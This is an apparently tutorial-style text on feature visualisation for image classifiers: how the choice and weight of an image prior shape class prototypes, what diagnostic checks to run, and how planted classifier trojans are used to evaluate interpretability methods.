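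In networks that average each channel over all positions before the last layer, repeating a part of an object can raise the channel's average. Suppose there are 7 by 7 positions and a fox's ear gives a response of 10 at one of them and 0 at the others. The average is about 0.2, but it rises to 10 if there is an ear at every position. A penalty on fine detail does little to prevent this repetition, since a dozen ears have no finer detail than one. The prior needs some information about whole objects. But the repetition is also partly due to the network. Nguyen and colleagues argue that if it had learned the global structure of a fox, many pairs of ears should have lowered its confidence.

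Odd colours arise because the search treats the three colour channels as independent, although in photographs they mostly rise and fall together. If each channel has a variance of 1 and each pair has a correlation of 0.9, the variance is 2.8 along the direction in which all three rise equally, from black to white, and only 0.1 along the directions that change the hue. Ascent on the raw values moves as readily towards pure green as towards white. Blurring and jitter do not correct this. If a prototype has smooth shapes but garish colours, the prior probably needs a constraint on colour, such as the decorrelated channels used in *Feature Visualization*.

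A grey picture with a few scattered edges can come from a prior that fits natural images poorly, though it may look like the result of too strong a prior, and the prior's weight may in fact be large. If the search maximises log p(c | x), the gradient with respect to the logit of class c is 1 − p(c | x). At 99.99 per cent confidence, this is only 0.0001, so the network has almost no further influence on the image, while the squared-norm penalty continues to pull every pixel towards grey. The search settles on the few edges that keep the network nearly certain, because the penalty does not favour completing the object.

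### Activations beyond those of real images

Unusually large activations are another sign of a weak prior. In *Fantastic DNN Classifiers and How to Identify them without Data*, Dean and Sarkar (2023) made prototypes with no prior for ResNet18, a mid-sized classifier. For one class from CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, they compared the prototypes' 512 activations in the layer before the output with those of the class's training images. The activations of prototypes from five random starts were near or above the upper quartile for the training images, and those of the most active units were far above it. More units exceeded the upper quartile in a network trained on all the data than in one trained on a small part of it.

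A quarter of the training images also lie above the middle half, so exceeding that range does not in itself put a prototype beyond every real image. A stricter check would compare each activation with the highest value in the training set. (Comparing whole layers in this way can also test how representative a prototype is.)

Fel and colleagues' Fourier prototypes for a vision transformer had a logit of 3.22 when the search used random transformations and 12.4 when it did not. Without the transformations, FID, which is lower for more realistic images, worsened from 259 to 312.5. The weaker prior thus produced almost four times the logit but less realistic images. If a change of settings suddenly raises the logit, it is worth checking whether the image has become less natural.

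*VITAL* compares prototypes with photographs of five dog breeds in a classifier's last hidden layer. It uses t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional points in two dimensions, keeping close neighbours together where possible. The photographs formed five clusters, while the prototypes from the Fourier-based methods collapsed onto a single point away from all of them. In that layer, the prototypes of different breeds were apparently more similar to one another than to photographs of their own breeds. How far away they were is unclear, because t-SNE does not preserve large distances.

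*VITAL*'s own prototypes fell in the middle of the right clusters, as expected of a method that matches the activations of real images. DeepInversion's prototypes also fell in the right clusters, but it was hard to recognise a dog in them. A prototype can therefore be a poor picture even if it lies close to real images, although lying far from them is still a warning sign.

Prototypes made without a prior do not always collapse. In Dean and Sarkar's best CIFAR-100 network, the average cosine similarity between prototypes was only about 0.19 in the layer before the output. Dog breeds are much more alike than most pairs of CIFAR-100 classes, which may explain part of the difference.

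### When the noise may be correct

So far, the static has looked like a defect of the search. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks respond to patterns people cannot see because those patterns really do predict the class. They call a feature f useful if it correlates with the label y, so that E[y f(x)] is above zero, where y is +1 or −1. A useful feature is non-robust if the worst small change to each input can reverse the correlation. Their main experiment is as follows:

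1. Take a training photograph and choose a target class without regard to what it shows.
2. Alter the photograph very slightly, until a standard classifier assigns it to the target class.
3. Label it with the target class. To a person, the label now looks simply wrong.
4. Train a new network on these photographs alone, and test it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

With random targets, the new network classified 63.3 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, it reached 87.9 per cent, compared with 96.6. In a stricter version of the experiment, the true class determined the target, so every dog might be labelled "cat". A network that learned the visible features would then misclassify nearly all ordinary photographs. Accuracy was still well above chance, at 43.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 64.4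 per cent on the ImageNet classes, so the slight alterations must have contained information that holds for real images.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that priors meant to make explanations readable "actually hide features" that matter to standard networks. For example, an input might consist of two numbers. In class A, the first has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. In class B, the means are −1 and −0.2, with the same standard deviations. The first number alone identifies the class 84 per cent of the time, and the second alone 98 per cent. Yet changing the second number by just over 0.2 is enough to make it indicate the wrong class on average.

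If the classes are equally common, the log-odds of A are 2x₁ + 40x₂, so ascent without a prior moves 20 times as fast along the second number as along the first. If it starts from zero, the second number reaches 20 when the first reaches its usual value of 1. The prototype correctly shows the feature on which the network relies most, but at 100 times its normal strength. With the true density as expert, the prototype is at (1, 0.2), where a viewer could easily miss the second number. The prototype made without a prior is therefore more informative about the network, though less informative about the data.

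This argument does not show that all the static in a prototype is predictive. Ilyas and colleagues altered real photographs very slightly, whereas a prototype usually starts as noise and changes a great deal. They also acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which no useful classifier can be learned. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights. Nothing in a search without a prior favours predictive patterns over these bugs.

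One way to tell a predictive pattern from a blind spot is to test the picture on another network, since two networks trained on the same data are more likely to share the pattern. Nguyen and colleagues did this with their regular fooling images. Two AlexNets that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same top label to 64.4 per cent of the images. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet to only 20.7 per cent of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet matched AlexNet on 17.3 per cent of those evolved for AlexNet. With 1000 classes, even these rates are far above chance. Many fooling images evidently contain a pattern that predicts the class, and many others exploit a blind spot in one network.

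People may also see more in such images than the word "unrecognisable" implies. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people chose the label they thought a computer would give an adversarial image. For most of the images, they picked the computer's label well above chance.

Dean and Sarkar's prototypes are further evidence that pictures made without a prior can contain information about the network. As a CIFAR-100 network's test accuracy rose from 55.6 to 72.3 per cent, the average dissimilarity between its prototypes rose from 0.707 to 0.811. Dissimilarity might therefore substitute for test data. But the network trained for longer as it received more data, so training time could explain part of the rise. Dissimilarity also doesn't rank networks by accuracy across datasets. It was 0.829 for a CIFAR-10 network with 94 per cent accuracy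 and 0.845 for a Tiny ImageNet network with 53.1 per cent.

### Networks that need almost no prior

If the noise came from the search alone, it should appear whatever the network. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, found that it does not. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers to withstand small changes to the input by minimising

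E[max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(x + δ, y)],

where L is the classification error and δ is the worst change of size up to ε. They then maximised single units in the last hidden layer with plain gradient methods and no regularisation, starting from noise or from random photographs. The robust networks gave recognisable features, and the same unit gave the same feature from different starts. Standard networks gave abstract patterns or images that still looked like the starting picture.

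Engstrom and colleagues also found the features in the test photographs that most activated the units, so the features were not just products of the search. They judged recognisability from example images, without human ratings. Santurkar, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, extended the result to class outputs. Maximising the class scores of one robust classifier was enough to generate images and fill in missing parts of photographs.

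The theory of Ilyas and colleagues suggests why. For two classes with Gaussian data, they show that robust training replaces each variance v with

v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4),

where λ falls as the permitted change grows. (This λ is not the weight of a prior.) The gradient for each number is proportional to its mean divided by its variance. In the two-number example, the standard gradient is 20 times as large for the second number as for the first. With λ = 10 the ratio falls to 1.7, and with λ = 1 it falls to 0.47. The ratio of the class means is 0.2. Ascent on the robust network therefore moves more nearly in the direction that leads from one class to the other, and needs less correction from a prior.

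Engstrom and colleagues describe robustness as a prior imposed during training. Their experiment shows that the noise depends on what the network has learned, and the experiment with relabelled photographs shows that some of what standard networks learn is real but invisible to people. Anyone explaining an existing standard classifier still needs a prior, because a recognisable prototype from a robust replacement only shows what the replacement has learned. The replacement relies on different features and is often somewhat less accurate.

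Unnatural patterns also occur with robust networks. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) compares adversarial examples made for standard and robust networks. Those for robust networks had less high-frequency content and more low- and middle-frequency content than those for standard networks, but they still had more high-frequency content than natural images. If prototypes behave the same way, checking only for fine static could miss coarser artefacts in a robust network's prototypes.

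### A diagnostic procedure

1. Make several prototypes from different random starts. Show them to someone who does not know the class, and disregard the network's confidence.
2. Compare their average spectrum with that of real images of the same size. If there is too much energy at short wavelengths, penalise fine detail more heavily. Skip this step for a method that fixes the spectrum.
3. If there is a grid, compare its spacing with the strides of the network's layers. Then shift the picture by one pixel and run it through the network again. If the activation drops sharply, add jitter.
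4. Compare the activation with the highest one among real images of the class. If it is much higher, increase the weight of the prior or add random transformations.
5. Paint over the extra copies of any repeated part. If the activation hardly changes, do not read anything into their number. If it falls, the copies were raising the score, and a prior that covers whole objects may be necessary.
6. If the picture is mostly grey, try weights ten times larger and ten times smaller. If it only changes between blank and noisy, replace the prior with a better-fitted one.
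7. Before discarding a noisy prototype, run it through a second network trained on the same data from different starting weights. If that network also assigns it to the class, the pattern may well come from the data, and the noisy version is worth keeping beside the regularised one. If it does not, the pattern is probably specific to the first network, which still matters to someone looking for that network's faults.

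## Recognising a prior that is too strong

When a prior is too strong, the picture looks realistic, with no static, grids or garish colours. People recognise the class at once, and the unit's activation is high. The picture may still reveal little about the network, because the search would have returned much the same picture for a network that had learned something else.

A prior can be too strong even when the activation is high. Zhou and colleagues steered a diffusion model towards pictures that strongly activate one internal feature of DINOv3, and also rewarded agreement with a fixed text prompt. Across four pictures, the score for agreement with the text rose from about 4 to 41, while the feature's activation stayed between 16 and 18. The pictures showed quite different things. Many pictures evidently activate the feature about equally, so the other terms in the search determine which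 one it returns.

### How the prior takes over

A strong prior can give two networks the same prototype even when they have no feature in common. In the earlier example with two numbers per input, the classes are centred on (2, 2) and (−2, −2), and the network uses only the first number. Suppose another network uses only the second. With the true density as expert, both networks have their prototype of class A at (2, 2). The squared-norm penalty at least gives them different prototypes, (0.80, 0) for the original network and (0, 0.80) for the new one.

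A strong prior can also turn an odd preference into an ordinary picture. Suppose a unit responds most to birds with a beak 5 centimetres long, and its response is lower by (b − 5)²/2 at any other length b. Real beaks have an average length of 2 centimetres and a standard deviation of 1, so the expert's log-density is lower by (b − 2)²/2. If λ is the weight of the prior, the prototype's beak has the length

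b = (5 + 2λ)/(1 + λ).

With λ = 1, the beak is 3.5 centimetres long, and an ornithologist might notice that it is unusual. Raising λ to 10 shortens it to 2.3 centimetres, which looks normal.

Some features that a unit responds to never appear in the picture because the prior cannot produce them. Nguyen and colleagues' 2016 generator usually gave more realistic pictures for hidden units than hand-written priors did, but it rendered the faces of people and animals badly. Searching over prompts has a similar limit. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, people rated pictures from the prompt-based DiffExplainer at only 1.95 out of 4, hardly better than those from MACO. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low score to features that no prompt can describe.

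Finally, the search may return something close to a stored example, as the expert with narrow kernels did in the one-dimensional example. Nguyen and colleagues checked their generator for this by finding the nearest training photograph of the same class for each prototype, comparing both pixels and activations in CaffeNet's eight layers. They found no sign of memorisation. The check should catch a copy, even a slightly shifted one, but not a prototype pieced together from several photographs.

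### The dumbbell with an arm attached

In June 2015, Alexander Mordvintsev, Christopher Olah and Mike Tyka of Google published prototypes of several classes in a blog post called *Inceptionism*. They used a weak prior that favoured the statistics of natural images, such as correlated neighbouring pixels. The dumbbell prototypes included muscular arms. Mordvintsev and his colleagues suggested that the network had perhaps never seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. This would matter to anyone validating the network, because the network might overlook a dumbbell lying on the floor.

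Whether a stronger prior would have kept the arms is a matter of reasoning here, not of test results. Let a be the rise in the network's log-probability when the picture gains an arm, and d the change in log p(x). The search keeps the arm if a + λd is above zero. With λ = 1 and invented values for a and d, three priors give these pictures:

| Prior | d | Network rewards the arm (a = 3) | Network ignores the arm (a = 0) |
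|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty | −1 | arm | no arm |
| Fitted to photographs of people lifting dumbbells | +4 | arm | arm |
| Fitted to catalogue photographs of dumbbells | −6 | no arm | no arm |

Only the smoothness penalty gives different pictures for the two networks. For both networks, the prior fitted to weightlifters adds an arm and the prior fitted to catalogues removes it.

Blurring, total variation and jitter would probably have kept the arms, as the smoothness penalty does in the table. A generator trained on ImageNet would probably have drawn them too, but they would be weak evidence of what the network has learned if most ImageNet photographs of dumbbells include an arm. The same goes for a method that matches the activations of 50 photographs of the class. Stable Diffusion might well have drawn a dumbbell on a white background, because its training pictures may include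 many from shops.

*Human-aligned Deep Learning* reports a similar case. Its prototypes of "llama" contained the diamond-shaped mesh of metal fences, which often appear in photographs of llamas. Hand-written priors contain no information about fences, so the mesh must have come from the network.

A generator can reveal such an association if the network changes while the prior stays the same. Nguyen and colleagues made prototypes from snapshots of CaffeNet during training. The early prototypes for "swimming trunks" showed people against a blue ocean, but by about 300,000 steps the prototypes showed the garment itself. The generator was the same throughout, so the change must have come from the network. The final prototype alone would not have shown that the network had once associated the class with the ocean.

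### Faults planted on purpose

Researchers can test whether a method reveals faults by planting some in a network first. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted twelve in a ResNet-50 by training it for two more passes through ImageNet with a small share of the photographs altered or relabelled. Each fault, which they call a trojan, links a trigger to a wrong class. Four triggers are small patches, such as a smiley emoji that leads to the label "bullfrog". Four are styles, such as the texture of elephant skin, which leads to "ice cream". The other four are ordinary objects, such as a fork, which can lead to "cicada". On test photographs, the patches and styles produced the intended wrong class 82 to 100 per cent of the time, and the objects did so 31 to 43 per cent of the time.

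Casper and colleagues then compared nine ways of synthesising pictures. For each method, 100 people looked at its ten best pictures for every fault and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5 per cent of the time. Six of the methods, and all nine together, gave these percentages of correct answers, averaged here by type of trigger:

| Method | Patches | Styles | Objects | All twelve |
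|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class logit, Fourier coefficients | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Class logit, CPPN | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Pixels of a pasted patch, total variation | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| Pasted patch from a generator, adjusted codes | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| Pasted patch from a generator, retrained | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| Pasted patch chosen from real images | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| Pictures from all nine methods | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

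A CPPN is a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position. The search adjusts the network's weights, and no photographs are needed to train it. The last three methods before the combined row rely on a generator. One of them, SNAFUE, uses the generator's patches only to find real image patches with similar activations. The remaining three methods scored between 12 and 24 per cent overall.

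Priors learned from photographs did best on ordinary objects, even though the faults involving them worked least reliably in the network. They did worse on the two drawn symbols. From the CPPN's pictures, 97 per cent of viewers identified the smiley and 73 per cent the green star. From the pictures made with the three learned priors, 34 to 71 per cent identified the smiley and 4 to 37 per cent the star. This fits the idea that a photographic prior hides a network's response to things that do not occur in photographs, but two symbols are a small sample. The CPPN failed on a strawberry patch, which 69 per cent of viewers recognised with the retrained generator.

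Viewers sometimes identified the pictures far less often than chance. Only one viewer in 100 identified the fork with the retrained generator, compared with 98 per cent when a generator's codes were adjusted and 83 per cent with the CPPN. Random guessing would have produced about 12 correct answers, so the retrained generator's pictures must have led viewers to a wrong option. The CPPN, a hand-written prior, also misled viewers, with rates of 0 or 1 per cent for three of the four styles.

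The methods compared differ in more than their priors. A patch only has to change how the network classifies the photograph it is pasted into, while an image that maximises the class logit can fill up with ordinary features of the class. The two methods that maximise the class logit differ mainly in how they represent the image, so the gap between 12 and 37 per cent is better evidence of the prior's effect. The test also favours strong priors, because Casper and colleagues chose triggers that people would recognise. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*, an invitation to a later round, states that the organisers expected "highly-regularized features" to help for this reason.

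### A later round with secret faults

The competition ran from September 2023 to March 2024. It asked entrants to beat the 49 per cent scored by the combined pictures, and to identify four more faults that the organisers had kept secret. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that an improved version of the retrained generator, by Yun and others at the Korean university UNIST, set a new record. Its makers also used it to identify all four secret triggers: a spoon for "lawn mower", a carrot for "drum", a chair for "coho salmon" and a potted plant for "punching bag".

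An entrant who used SNAFUE found only the spoon. He guessed a barrel for the drum and boxing gloves for the punching bag. The network may well respond to both, since a barrel looks like a drum and boxing gloves often appear beside a punching bag. But one would expect these associations without looking at the network, and he gave them instead of the strange ones the organisers had planted.

A weak prior doesn't guarantee that a fault will appear. The entry with the weakest prior, Prototype Generation by Tagade and Rumbelow, optimised pixels with random transformations and a minimal penalty on high frequencies, to avoid artefacts that look sensible but do not reflect what the network has learned. Tagade and Rumbelow identified three of the four secret triggers, yet MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* ranks their entry last of four in the test with viewers. They also found that maximising the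 logit tended to hide a planted trigger behind the stronger natural features of the class, and this tendency remained when they replaced the logit with a cosine similarity.

The only other entry to find all four secret triggers was TextCAVs, by Angus Nicolson, which ranks words by how strongly the class responds to them and generates no images. Like the entry by Yun and others, it compared the faulty network with one that had no planted faults. This comparison cancels out anything the words or the generator contribute regardless of the network. Outside a competition, however, a clean copy of the network is seldom available.

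Planted faults may also be too easy to detect. Casper and colleagues (2023) caution that a trojan usually creates a stronger association than a fault that arises in ordinary training. Carnemolla and colleagues instead used faults that nobody had planted. They chose 30 classes from Salient ImageNet, a dataset that records whether a classifier's main features belong to the object or are spurious. In 15 of these classes, all of the top five features were spurious. But such features are often part of the object's usual background, which Stable Diffusion could draw without guidance from the classifier.

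### Networks trained on altered photographs

Nguyen and colleagues asked directly whether their pictures show what the units prefer or what the prior prefers. They trained three networks with CaffeNet's architecture on 2000 classes each. Half of the classes contained ordinary ImageNet photographs. The other half contained altered ones, which differed between the networks:

- photographs cut into quarters and put back together in random order;
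- photographs with the colour channels exchanged;
- photographs blurred with a radius of 3 pixels.

The same generator, trained on unaltered photographs, then produced prototypes for both halves. Prototypes for the ordinary classes often had coherent objects, natural colours and sharp detail, while those for the altered classes had scrambled objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail, depending on the network. The generator can therefore produce images that lack the whole objects, natural colours or sharp detail of its training photographs.

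In a related experiment, Nguyen and colleagues studied five classes whose prototypes showed fragments or unusual views, including "school bus" and "Irish terrier". They moved the few photographs with a standard view, between 2 and 18 per cent of each class, into a separate class and trained a new network. The prototypes for the new classes showed an entire bus and a standing terrier. Those for the remaining photographs stayed fragmentary, so the fragments came from what the network had learned about a varied class, not from the method's inability to draw a bus.

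They also trained networks on 10 and 25 per cent of ImageNet. These networks reached 20.2 and 31.5 per cent accuracy on new photographs, compared with 57.4 per cent for a well-trained one. Their prototypes were worse but still recognisable. Even the weakest network had learned a good deal, since 20.2 per cent is about 200 times the chance level for 1000 classes, so the recognisable prototypes need not be the generator's doing.

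All these comparisons were made by eye, without measurements or ratings. The alterations also affected the whole of every photograph in a class, so a generator that can show them might still suppress a small oddity, such as a label in one corner. None of these tests would detect a detail that the generator adds and the network ignores, such as the branch under a bird.

### The dispute over the generator's contribution

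Fel and colleagues argue that if a generator restricts the search, the network's contribution cannot be separated from the generator's, and *VITAL* makes the same objection. Fel and colleagues excluded all methods with learned priors from their comparison, partly because such priors are bound to do well on realism scores.

Nguyen and colleagues reply with the altered photographs and with tests on other networks. For a network that classifies places, their pictures of hidden units agreed well with the results of an independent method, in which researchers cover parts of real photographs and record where the activation drops. They also generated a video frame by frame for a network that recognises activities. The frames did not follow one another smoothly, possibly because the generator produces still images. But when Nguyen and colleagues shuffled the frames of a real video, a test that did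 not involve the generator, the network's output hardly changed. This supported what the prototype had suggested, that the network ignores the order of frames.

Fel and colleagues are right about a single picture, since in the two-number example nobody could tell from a prototype at (2, 2) which number the network uses. But they overstate the case in saying that hand-written priors give faithful pictures because those pictures depend only on the network. A blur removes fur whatever the network has learned, and MACO imposes the average spectrum of ImageNet. Unlike a learned prior, a hand-written prior can't add a recognisable arm or fence by itself, so when such an object appears it is better evidence of what the network has learned.

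Comparing networks can show more than a single prototype can. If two networks give different prototypes with the same generator and settings, and the difference persists over many random starts, it must come from the networks. However, identical prototypes do not show that the networks are alike.

### Controls for the prior's contribution

The simplest control is to run the prior alone by setting the class term to zero, keeping the same starting points, prompts and reference photographs, and producing a few dozen pictures. If the class already appears, its presence in the prototype is not evidence about the network. A prior fitted to all kinds of photographs will return all kinds of objects, so it is more useful to check which features appear together. In the two-number example, the expert alone returns (2, 2) or (−2, −2), never (2, −2), so if a network uses only one of the numbers, the prior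 will supply the other. Similarly, if nearly every dumbbell from a generator has an arm, an arm in the prototype is weak evidence about the network.

An untrained network provides a stricter test, because the search still has a gradient to follow. The test repeats the search with the same settings after randomising all the network's weights, or only those of the class output. A recognisable dumbbell would then have to come from the prior. A blur would show that training matters to the picture, but not that every detail comes from training. A network that differs from the original in only one respect, such as one trained without the photographs in which someone holds the dumbbell, is more informative.

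Comparing prototypes made with different priors helps to identify doubtful details. At least one of the priors should be hand-written, because two generators trained on similar photographs may add the same detail, such as an arm. If a detail appears with only one prior, a researcher can paint it out of the prototype and measure the logit again. The logit is a better measure than the probability, which may be so close to 1 that it hardly changes. If the logit stays the same, the detail was not needed for the network's score in that picture. In the two-number example, changing the first number from 2 to −2 lowers the log-odds of class A from 8 to −8, while changing the second has no effect.

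The remaining control is to plant a fault and look for it. For a skin lesion classifier, a researcher could relabel some photographs of harmless lesions that contain a coin as malignant, then retrain a copy of the classifier. The researcher checks on new photographs that a coin changes the copy's answer, makes prototypes from the copy with the original settings, and shows them to people who do not know about the coin. If they can't find it, the absence of another object, such as a ruler, from the original prototype is no reason to trust the classifier. If they find it, the method can reveal a fault of that kind and strength, though it could miss a weaker one.

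## Setting the strength of the prior

The strength of the prior can be set anywhere between having no effect on the picture and determining it entirely, and publications often report a single setting. *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (2025), for example, reports a total-variation coefficient of 0.01, held constant over 2048 steps. Flovik justifies his two penalty weights by saying that they help keep the image "visually coherent, rather than adversarial or noisy".

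The effect of a weight such as 0.01 depends on how the penalty is computed, how the pixels are scaled, and how large the network's logits are. For a 224-by-224 colour image, a penalty that sums over the pixel values is 150,528 times as large as one that averages over them. Rescaling the pixels from a range of 0 to 1 to a range of 0 to 255 multiplies a squared penalty by about 65,000. A researcher therefore has to tune the weight again for each network and each penalty.

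### A tuning procedure

1. Write down the quantity to maximise before making any pictures, and keep it fixed.
2. Run real images through the network and record the unit's activation: the median for members of the class, and the highest value for any image.
3. Choose a first weight that makes the two terms of the objective similar in size. If members of the class have a median logit of 12 and an average squared norm of 150,000, this weight is 12/150,000, or 0.00008.
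4. Repeat the search with weights 10, 100 and 1000 times larger and smaller, and with a weight of zero. Add more weights where the pictures change most.
5. Use the same ten or so random starts and the same number of steps for every weight. Since stopping early also acts as a prior, double the steps in a few runs to see whether the pictures change.
6. For each run, record the activation of the finished picture, without random transformations, and at least one realism score.
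7. Drop any setting if another gives both a higher activation and a better realism score.
8. Choose among the remaining settings according to the purpose of the prototype, and publish the whole series with its scores.

A prototype meant to represent the class's data should produce an activation close to the median for real members of the class. Someone looking for faults in the network should also keep the images made with weaker priors, even if they are ugly. With a hand-written prior, an object such as a ruler is better evidence about the network if it appears at every prior weight over a hundredfold range than if it appears at only one. This doesn't hold when the prior is a generator, because a generator can produce the ruler at any weight.

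Some priors have no weight to vary. MACO, for example, fixes the magnitude of each spatial frequency, so a researcher can instead vary the size of the random crops and the amount of noise.

### Logit or probability

The choice in step 1 affects everything after it. The gradient of the log-probability of class c is

∂log p(c | x)/∂x = Σ_{j≠c} p(j | x) (∂z_c/∂x − ∂z_j/∂x).

Each rival class j contributes to the gradient in proportion to the probability the network still gives it. Once those probabilities are close to zero, nearly all the changes to the image come from the prior, as in the mostly grey pictures described earlier. Certainty does not shrink the gradient of the logit, ∂z_c/∂x.

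Suppose the body of a bell pepper already gives the pepper class log-odds of 10 against all the others, and adding a stalk would raise the pepper logit by 5. The stalk would then raise the log-probability by only 0.000045. If a smoothness penalty subtracts 0.01 for the stalk's edges, maximizing the log-probability leaves the stalk out, even though the network responds to it. Maximizing the logit includes the stalk, because the gain of 5 is larger than the penalty.

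In the one-dimensional example, the weight λ affects the two objectives differently. Class A is centred on 2, the logits are 2x for class A and −2x for class B, and the single Gaussian adds a penalty of λx²/10.

| Weight λ | Prototype from the log-probability | Prototype from the logit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1.26 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 1.76 | 1000 |

With the log-probability, cutting the weight by a factor of 1000 moves the prototype by less than one and a half standard deviations of the class. If the pictures hardly change as the weight varies, the reason may only be that this objective is not very sensitive to the weight. With the logit, the weight needs much finer steps. Only a weight of 5 puts the prototype at the centre of class A, and any weight below about 1.9 puts it beyond about 5.2, which is typically the highest value among a thousand members of A.

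*Feature Visualization* also tried a mathematically equivalent form of the probability objective that is usually easier to optimise, and found it no better than the raw probability. This is some evidence against Nguyen, Clune and colleagues' explanation that the raw probability fails because its gradient vanishes at the start of the search. Both forms lose their gradient as the probability approaches 1, so that may be the larger problem.

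According to *Feature Visualization*, class probabilities can be a very principled objective if the prior is a strong generative model. This is because, in the Bayesian derivation, a well-fitted prior density should supply the image details that the class label doesn't specify. A blur or a squared norm can't supply sensible details, so the logit is the better default objective for hand-written priors.

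### Comparing the activation with real images

A logit has no upper limit, so the researcher needs some reference for how high it should go. In Zhou and colleagues' method, that reference is the average activation m that the images should reach. The researcher chooses m, which determines β in the distribution p(x) exp(βs(x)). This distribution peaks at the image that maximises s(x) + (1/β) log p(x), so β corresponds to a prior weight of λ = 1/β.

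If activations on natural images follow a Gaussian with mean μ and variance v, the solution is

β = (m − μ)/v,

and the resulting distribution has a divergence of (m − μ)²/(2v) nats from natural images. With a mean of 0 and a variance of 4, a target of 6 gives β = 1.5, a prior weight of 2/3 and a divergence of 4.5 nats. Doubling the target to 12 halves the weight to 1/3 and quadruples the divergence to 18 nats.

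Zhou and colleagues measured how far raising the target activation moved samples from the original distribution in a two-dimensional example where that distribution was known. They used total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. As the target rose from 5 to 6 to 7, the distance rose from 0.15 to 0.31 to 0.51. Keeping only the points above a threshold, with the same average activation, gave larger distances of 0.20, 0.42 and 0.62. The example confirms the mathematics, but for photographs the density is only an estimate and the researcher must still choose the target.

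The activation produced by the strongest real images is a reasonable target, and common methods can fall short of it. *VITAL* compared pictures generated for 90 intermediate units in ResNet-50 with the 50 ImageNet photographs that activated each unit most. One measure was the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a generated picture activates the unit more than one of those photographs does. It was 0.31 for the Fourier method, 0.26 for MACO and 0.56 for *VITAL*'s own method.

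A perfect search without a prior would reach at least as high an activation as any real image, so values below one half mean that the prior lowered the activation or that the search stopped too early or got stuck. If the activation stays low when the search is repeated without the prior, the search itself is probably the cause.

### What the realism scores measure

Fel and colleagues use three scores to compare prototypes. Their plausibility score is the distance from a prototype to the nearest real image of its class,

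d(x) = min_{x′} ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖,

where h gives the activations in the studied network's intermediate layers. Lower is better, and an exact copy of one of the real images would score zero. A bizarre picture could also score well if the network's activations for it happened to resemble those for a photograph.

FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares a whole set of pictures with a set of real ones. A separate network turns every picture into a list of numbers, and the score is

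FID = ‖μ_g − μ_r‖² + Tr(Σ_g + Σ_r − 2(Σ_g Σ_r)^{1/2}),

where μ_g and Σ_g are the mean and covariance of those lists for the generated pictures, and μ_r and Σ_r are the same for the real ones. With a single number per picture, this reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the real pictures have mean 0 and standard deviation 3, a set of identical pictures at 0 scores 9, although each one is perfectly typical. FID therefore favours sets with realistic variety as well as realistic pictures, and it cannot score a single prototype.

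The transfer score is the share of prototypes that other classifiers assign to the intended class. Fel and colleagues used six classifiers on 500 prototypes, one per class. For FlexiViT, a vision transformer, the six recognised between 64 and 96 per cent of MACO's prototypes, compared with 25 to 61 per cent of the Fourier method's. A high score means the prototypes show something many networks use. A prototype that correctly reveals a fault peculiar to the studied network would score badly. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that informative prototypes might do worse on their scores.

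*VITAL* adds a score based on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Each class is represented by the average of 80 text vectors, one for each sentence template such as "a photo of a {label}". A picture counts as correct if its own vector is more similar to the average for its class than to any other class's average, and the score is the share of correct pictures. Anything that makes a picture easier to name can raise the score, including a typical background that the studied classifier may ignore.

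### MACO's ablation on FlexiViT

Fel and colleagues removed parts of MACO one after another, so each row of this table from "without the mask" to "and without noise" reports a version that also lacks everything removed in the rows above it. The mask is the transparency layer that fades the areas the search changed least.

| Method | Logit | FID | Plausibility distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO, complete | 5.12 | 211.0 | 571.68 |
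| without the mask | 5.05 | 208.1 | 617.9 |
| and without random crops | 8.18 | 299.2 | 680.1 |
| and without noise | 11.7 | 324.5 | 707.3 |
| Fourier method | 3.22 | 259.0 | 673.3 |
| Fourier method without transformations | 12.4 | 312.5 | 735.9 |

Removing the crops and the noise more than doubles the logit but worsens both realism measures. Fel and colleagues conclude that this trade-off is inherent, and that plausible images close to natural ones do not necessarily maximise the logit.

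The trade-off between logit and realism is clear within each method but doesn't hold across methods. Complete MACO has a higher logit than the ordinary Fourier method and is more realistic on both measures, so a researcher would drop that Fourier setting at step 7 of the tuning procedure. A better prior can therefore improve both, and a researcher has to trade one for the other only when no available setting improves both.

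Fixing the magnitudes helps much less without crops or noise. MACO then has a worse FID than the Fourier method without transformations, but a better plausibility distance. Much of MACO's advantage in FID seems to depend on the crops.

Removing the crops raises the logit by 3.1 but worsens FID by 91, while removing the noise raises the logit by 3.5 and worsens FID by only 25. The noise was always removed after the crops, so the table does not show the effect of removing the noise alone.

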